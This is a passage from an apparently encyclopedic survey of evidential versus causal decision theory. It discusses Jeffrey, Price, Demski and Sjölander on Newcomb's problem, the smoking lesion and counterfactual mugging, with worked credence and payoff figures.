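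Jeffrey concludes that this smoker is trying to discover how their mind is already made up. Their genes fix their probability of continuing at either 0.9 or 0.5, so neither continuing nor quitting is strictly an option. He still thinks it would be foolish for them to quit.

For Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey imagines that the choice and the prediction are two independent draws from an urn of tickets marked "one box" and "both boxes". The participant doesn't know the proportions and initially considers all of them equally likely. Suppose that as they deliberate, they come to think the urn contains mostly "both boxes" tickets. Jeffrey's model then gives these figures:

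| Credence in taking both boxes | Credence that the box is full, given one box | Credence that the box is full, given both boxes | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | one box |
| 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.091 | one box |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | one box |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | both boxes |

In the last row, the two credences differ by slightly less than 0.001, and taking both boxes is $1 better. Deliberation has changed the conditional credences and eventually the recommendation. Jeffrey concludes that Newcomb problems are not real decision problems. He compares them to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to its starting point, where each part makes sense but the whole doesn't. He had earlier accepted Newcomb problems as decision problems and thought that taking both boxes was correct.

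Rigidity removes the standard counterexamples to EDT, but it doesn't settle how many boxes to take for someone who must still choose. Whether rigidity holds also depends on how the participant expects their credences to change, which is part of the framing. If they think the predictor is right about 90% of people however long those people deliberate, their conditional credences can stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Newcomb's problem then satisfies Jeffrey's condition, and EDT recommends taking one box. Jeffrey accepts this for a perfect predictor, but finds it hard to believe that the credences could stay constant.

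Stern discusses a related proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who treat options as *interventions*. An intervention is an outside influence that sets the act without being caused by anything else in the model. On this view, participants should compare the news value of intervening to take one box with that of intervening to take both. An intervention is normally no evidence about earlier events, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The pregnant woman is an exception, because she already knows about something that smoking could cause. Stern tries to handle such exceptions with a strong condition on genuine choice, which requires every option to have the same chance immediately before the agent chooses.

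This turns the dispute between EDT and CDT into a dispute about agency, which Stern counts as progress. But participants who trust the predictor have good reason to think they are not intervening. Under the proposal, they should still choose as if they were, however unlikely that is. One-boxers have no reason to agree unless they already think that only uncaused choices matter.

### The deliberator's point of view

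Price also thinks that evidence looks different to someone who is deliberating, but he draws a different conclusion about Newcomb's problem. He compares causation to objective chance. Lewis held that part of what makes something a chance is its role in guiding how confident we should be. Price proposes that causation similarly guides our credences about outcomes given our acts. On his view, B depends causally on A if an expert who was deciding whether to do A would treat A as evidence about B. If causal beliefs are expert advice about evidence, EDT and CDT can't conflict.

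He motivates this with a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. A reliable source with a crystal ball then tells you that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when you bet. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis agreed that such information should override the chances.

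Now suppose you may also decline to bet, though you have no reason to, since you can't lose. The crystal ball's predictions cover only occasions when you bet, and Lewis's version of CDT uses credences that aren't conditional on your act. Price argues that this version must therefore use the even odds and recommend betting on heads. If so, adding an option you have no reason to take reverses the theory's recommendation.

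A causal theorist can answer that if you are 99% sure you will bet, your unconditional credence in heads is only 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.015, so CDT still recommends tails. Price's argument works only if you have no credence about whether you will bet. He thinks deliberation excludes such credences, but many philosophers disagree.

Price tests whether an act is evidence by asking what would happen if a random device chose it. People assigned to smoke would have the gene just as often as people assigned to give up smoking. Someone deciding whether to smoke should therefore not treat smoking as evidence of the gene, and evidential and causal decision theory both recommend smoking. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem can foresee even the device's selection, people assigned to take one box will still find the million, so Price recommends taking one box. Causal theorists can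 object that the choice doesn't affect the prediction. Price replies that they may keep their notion of causation, but must then explain why it should guide choices in such strange cases.

With a more realistic predictor, the same test favors taking both boxes. Neal's statistical predictor uses facts about people's backgrounds, which wouldn't help it predict a random device. Price accepts that the test favors taking both boxes in semi-realistic versions of the problem.

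Price argues that agents should think about their own choices as if they were random because they have a special authority about what they will do. If they knew of some earlier event that was supposed to guarantee a certain act, they could do something else and break the connection. Michael Dummett used this argument to show that people can coherently try to influence only what they can't find out before they act. The argument would also count against the pregnant woman's oracle, who claims to know the result of a choice that the woman hasn't made.

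The argument doesn't cover Neal's predictor, because participants don't know what it has predicted and so can't deliberately prove it wrong. The predictor is right about 77% of people who deliberate in the ordinary way, but it would do no better than chance with people who tossed a coin. Price says that if a correlation holds when people deliberate, it must also hold when they choose at random, because acting on a random result is a special case of deliberation. But a correlation can hold for people who deliberate in general and fail for the few who use coins. Participants who aren't using a coin need a further reason to apply the coin-tossers' statistics to themselves.

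### Credences that match the frequencies

Abram Demski, who devised the smoke-loving robots, treats a decision problem as a process that takes any decision rule as input and produces a history of what happens, whereas philosophers usually describe a problem by listing an agent's options, credences and utilities at one moment. Demski's process can consult the rule more than once, as when a predictor works out what an agent would do. A problem is *calibrated* for an agent if the credences it gives the agent match the frequencies that result when *that* agent faces it.

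The smoking lesion case is not calibrated for an agent that knows it follows CDT. CDT tells the agent to smoke whether or not it has the lesion. If everybody follows CDT, smoking isn't more common among people with the lesion, so the statistics in the story are false. If other people choose differently, the statistics may be true of them, but the agent has no reason to apply them to itself. Demski thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent about its situation and then criticize its choice.

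The standard has two versions. *Observation calibration* requires the agent's credences after an observation to match the true probabilities given that observation. The predictor may still check what the agent would do after seeing something that never happens. *Subjective-state calibration* counts every occasion on which the process applies the rule to a given set of credences, including hypothetical ones that the predictor considers.

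Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the first version. Participants who actually see a full box are right to be certain that it is full, even though people who would take both boxes seldom see one. But the usual description can fail the second version. Suppose the predictor is perfect and imagines each participant once, looking at a full box. If a participant would take only that box, the process uses their rule twice, once in imagination and once in reality, so the box is really full in half of those uses. If a participant would take both, the process uses their rule with a full box only in imagination, so the box is never really full. Either participant would be wrong to be certain that the box is full.

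Demski repairs this by letting participants know that they see what *appears* to be a full box and that they might exist only in the predictor's imagination. Someone who gives a credence of 0.5 each to being real and being imagined can then have the same reason to take one box as Neal's simulated participant, without being updateless. This version needs a rule for counting real and imagined occasions, so it brings in the disputes about self-locating belief, which Demski considers a disadvantage.

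The first version fits more naturally with updateless theories. If we rank decision rules by their average results across the whole process, the best rule is to take one box when both are transparent and to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski prefers this version because it seems more general. But averaging over the whole process already means judging rules from a point before the observation. A defender of updateful EDT can accept that the problem is calibrated and still ask what to do after seeing the million.

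Updateless theories also need more information than the agent's current credences contain. Consider a counterfactual mugging in which a predictor pays $10,000 if some mathematical statement is true and the agent would have handed over $100 if it were false. The agent has since proved it false. If the agent's original credence in the statement was 0.5, the policy of paying is worth $4,950. If it was 0.001, the policy is worth 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90. The agent's current credences about the statement are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which policy was better. Someone has to supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it should include. Demski considers this a real disadvantage. Updateful EDT needs only the credences the agent has now, and CDT needs those and some causal information.

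Requiring calibrated credences excludes many of the people Lewis wanted decision theory to advise, because people who don't know themselves well are often miscalibrated. Demski answers that someone designing an agent wouldn't deliberately make it miscalibrated, though he accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken and that a fuller theory would describe how they learn. Calibration also doesn't constrain credences about acts the agent never performs, because there are no frequencies for those credences to match. The pessimist who always takes the $5 therefore passes, unless we also require the agent to try each act occasionally.

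Calibration also does not always make EDT and CDT agree. When Demski's robots settle into a stable pattern, their credences match the frequencies, but smoke-lovers still do better by following CDT.

### Imposing a theory on everyone

In June 2026, Sjölander published a model that gives an explicit way to score decision theories. It separates the facts about a population from each agent's subjective model of those facts. EDT agents choose the act that, in their subjective model, has the highest average utility among people who perform it. CDT agents choose the act that, in their subjective model, would produce the highest average utility if everyone had to perform it. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made the whole population follow it.

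Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, assuming that each theory's followers have correct models of the averages their theory uses and that following a theory affects people's utility only by changing what they do. In the proof, everyone who follows a given theory has the same averages, so they all choose the same act. CDT's followers choose the act with the best average effect, so no other single act can do better.

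In the hospital's records, for example, the raw death rates among the 2,000 patients were 45.5% with the drug and 16% without it. If every doctor used these rates and followed Sjölander's version of EDT, none would give the drug, and 800 patients would die. If every doctor followed CDT, they would all give it, and 550 would die.

But this version of EDT requires a particular reference class, which a doctor who hasn't examined her patient has reason to reject. The doctors' models are also correct only about the population before the policy-maker intervenes. Once nobody gives the drug, 40% of untreated patients die, not 16%. If the doctors occasionally gave the drug by accident and had to calibrate their credences to the new situation, they would find death rates of 27.5% with the drug and 40% without it, and EDT would score as well as CDT. Sjölander notes a "touch of circularity" in assuming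 correct beliefs about acts that those beliefs help to produce, and answers that the beliefs come first and the facts may later match them, but in the hospital case the facts don't come to match the doctors' beliefs.

The model also includes a third theory, *personal decision theory*, which recommends that agents maximize their own utility instead of the population's average. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, CDT in Sjölander's sense recommends smoking to everyone, while the personal theory recommends it only to the 60%. The personal theory scores at least as well as any other theory under the same assumptions, but its followers must know exactly what each act would bring them, which in Newcomb's problem would require knowing what is in the opaque box.

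The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory that people follow. Sjölander supposes that CDT's followers all take both boxes and EDT's followers all take one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Imposing CDT gains each participant $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT scores higher if Δ is less than 0.001.

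Sjölander's threshold resembles Jeffrey's, but it depends on what a change of theory would cause rather than on what a participant's act is evidence of. These can differ greatly. If the predictor uses only people's birthplaces and old records of how others chose, changing people's theory doesn't affect its predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher than EDT, even if the predictor has been right 90% of the time. If the predictor reads brain activity that depends on people's theory, Δ might be 0.5, and EDT would score $499,000 higher. For some predictors, a theory that recommends randomizing scores best. Suppose the probability of a two-box prediction is the square of the probability that people take both boxes. The best theory then recommends taking both with a probability of 0.0005, which scores 25 cents higher than always taking one box.

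Sjölander acknowledges that the right metric depends on one's perspective, and chooses a policy-maker's. That choice favors causal reasoning, because this metric measures the effects of *making* people follow a theory. An evidentialist could instead compare the average wealth of people who already follow each theory. If the predictor is accurate, this comparison favors EDT whatever Δ is, but two-boxers already deny that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer.

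The score also depends on when the policy-maker acts. If people learn a theory before the predictor examines them, Δ can be large and EDT can win. If they learn it after the predictor has filled the boxes, Δ is 0 and CDT wins, however accurate the predictor is. Participants who first hear about the boxes after they are filled are in the second situation, so the metric favors taking both boxes if they use it to judge what they can still change. It could favor taking one box only if they judged their choice from a time before the prediction.
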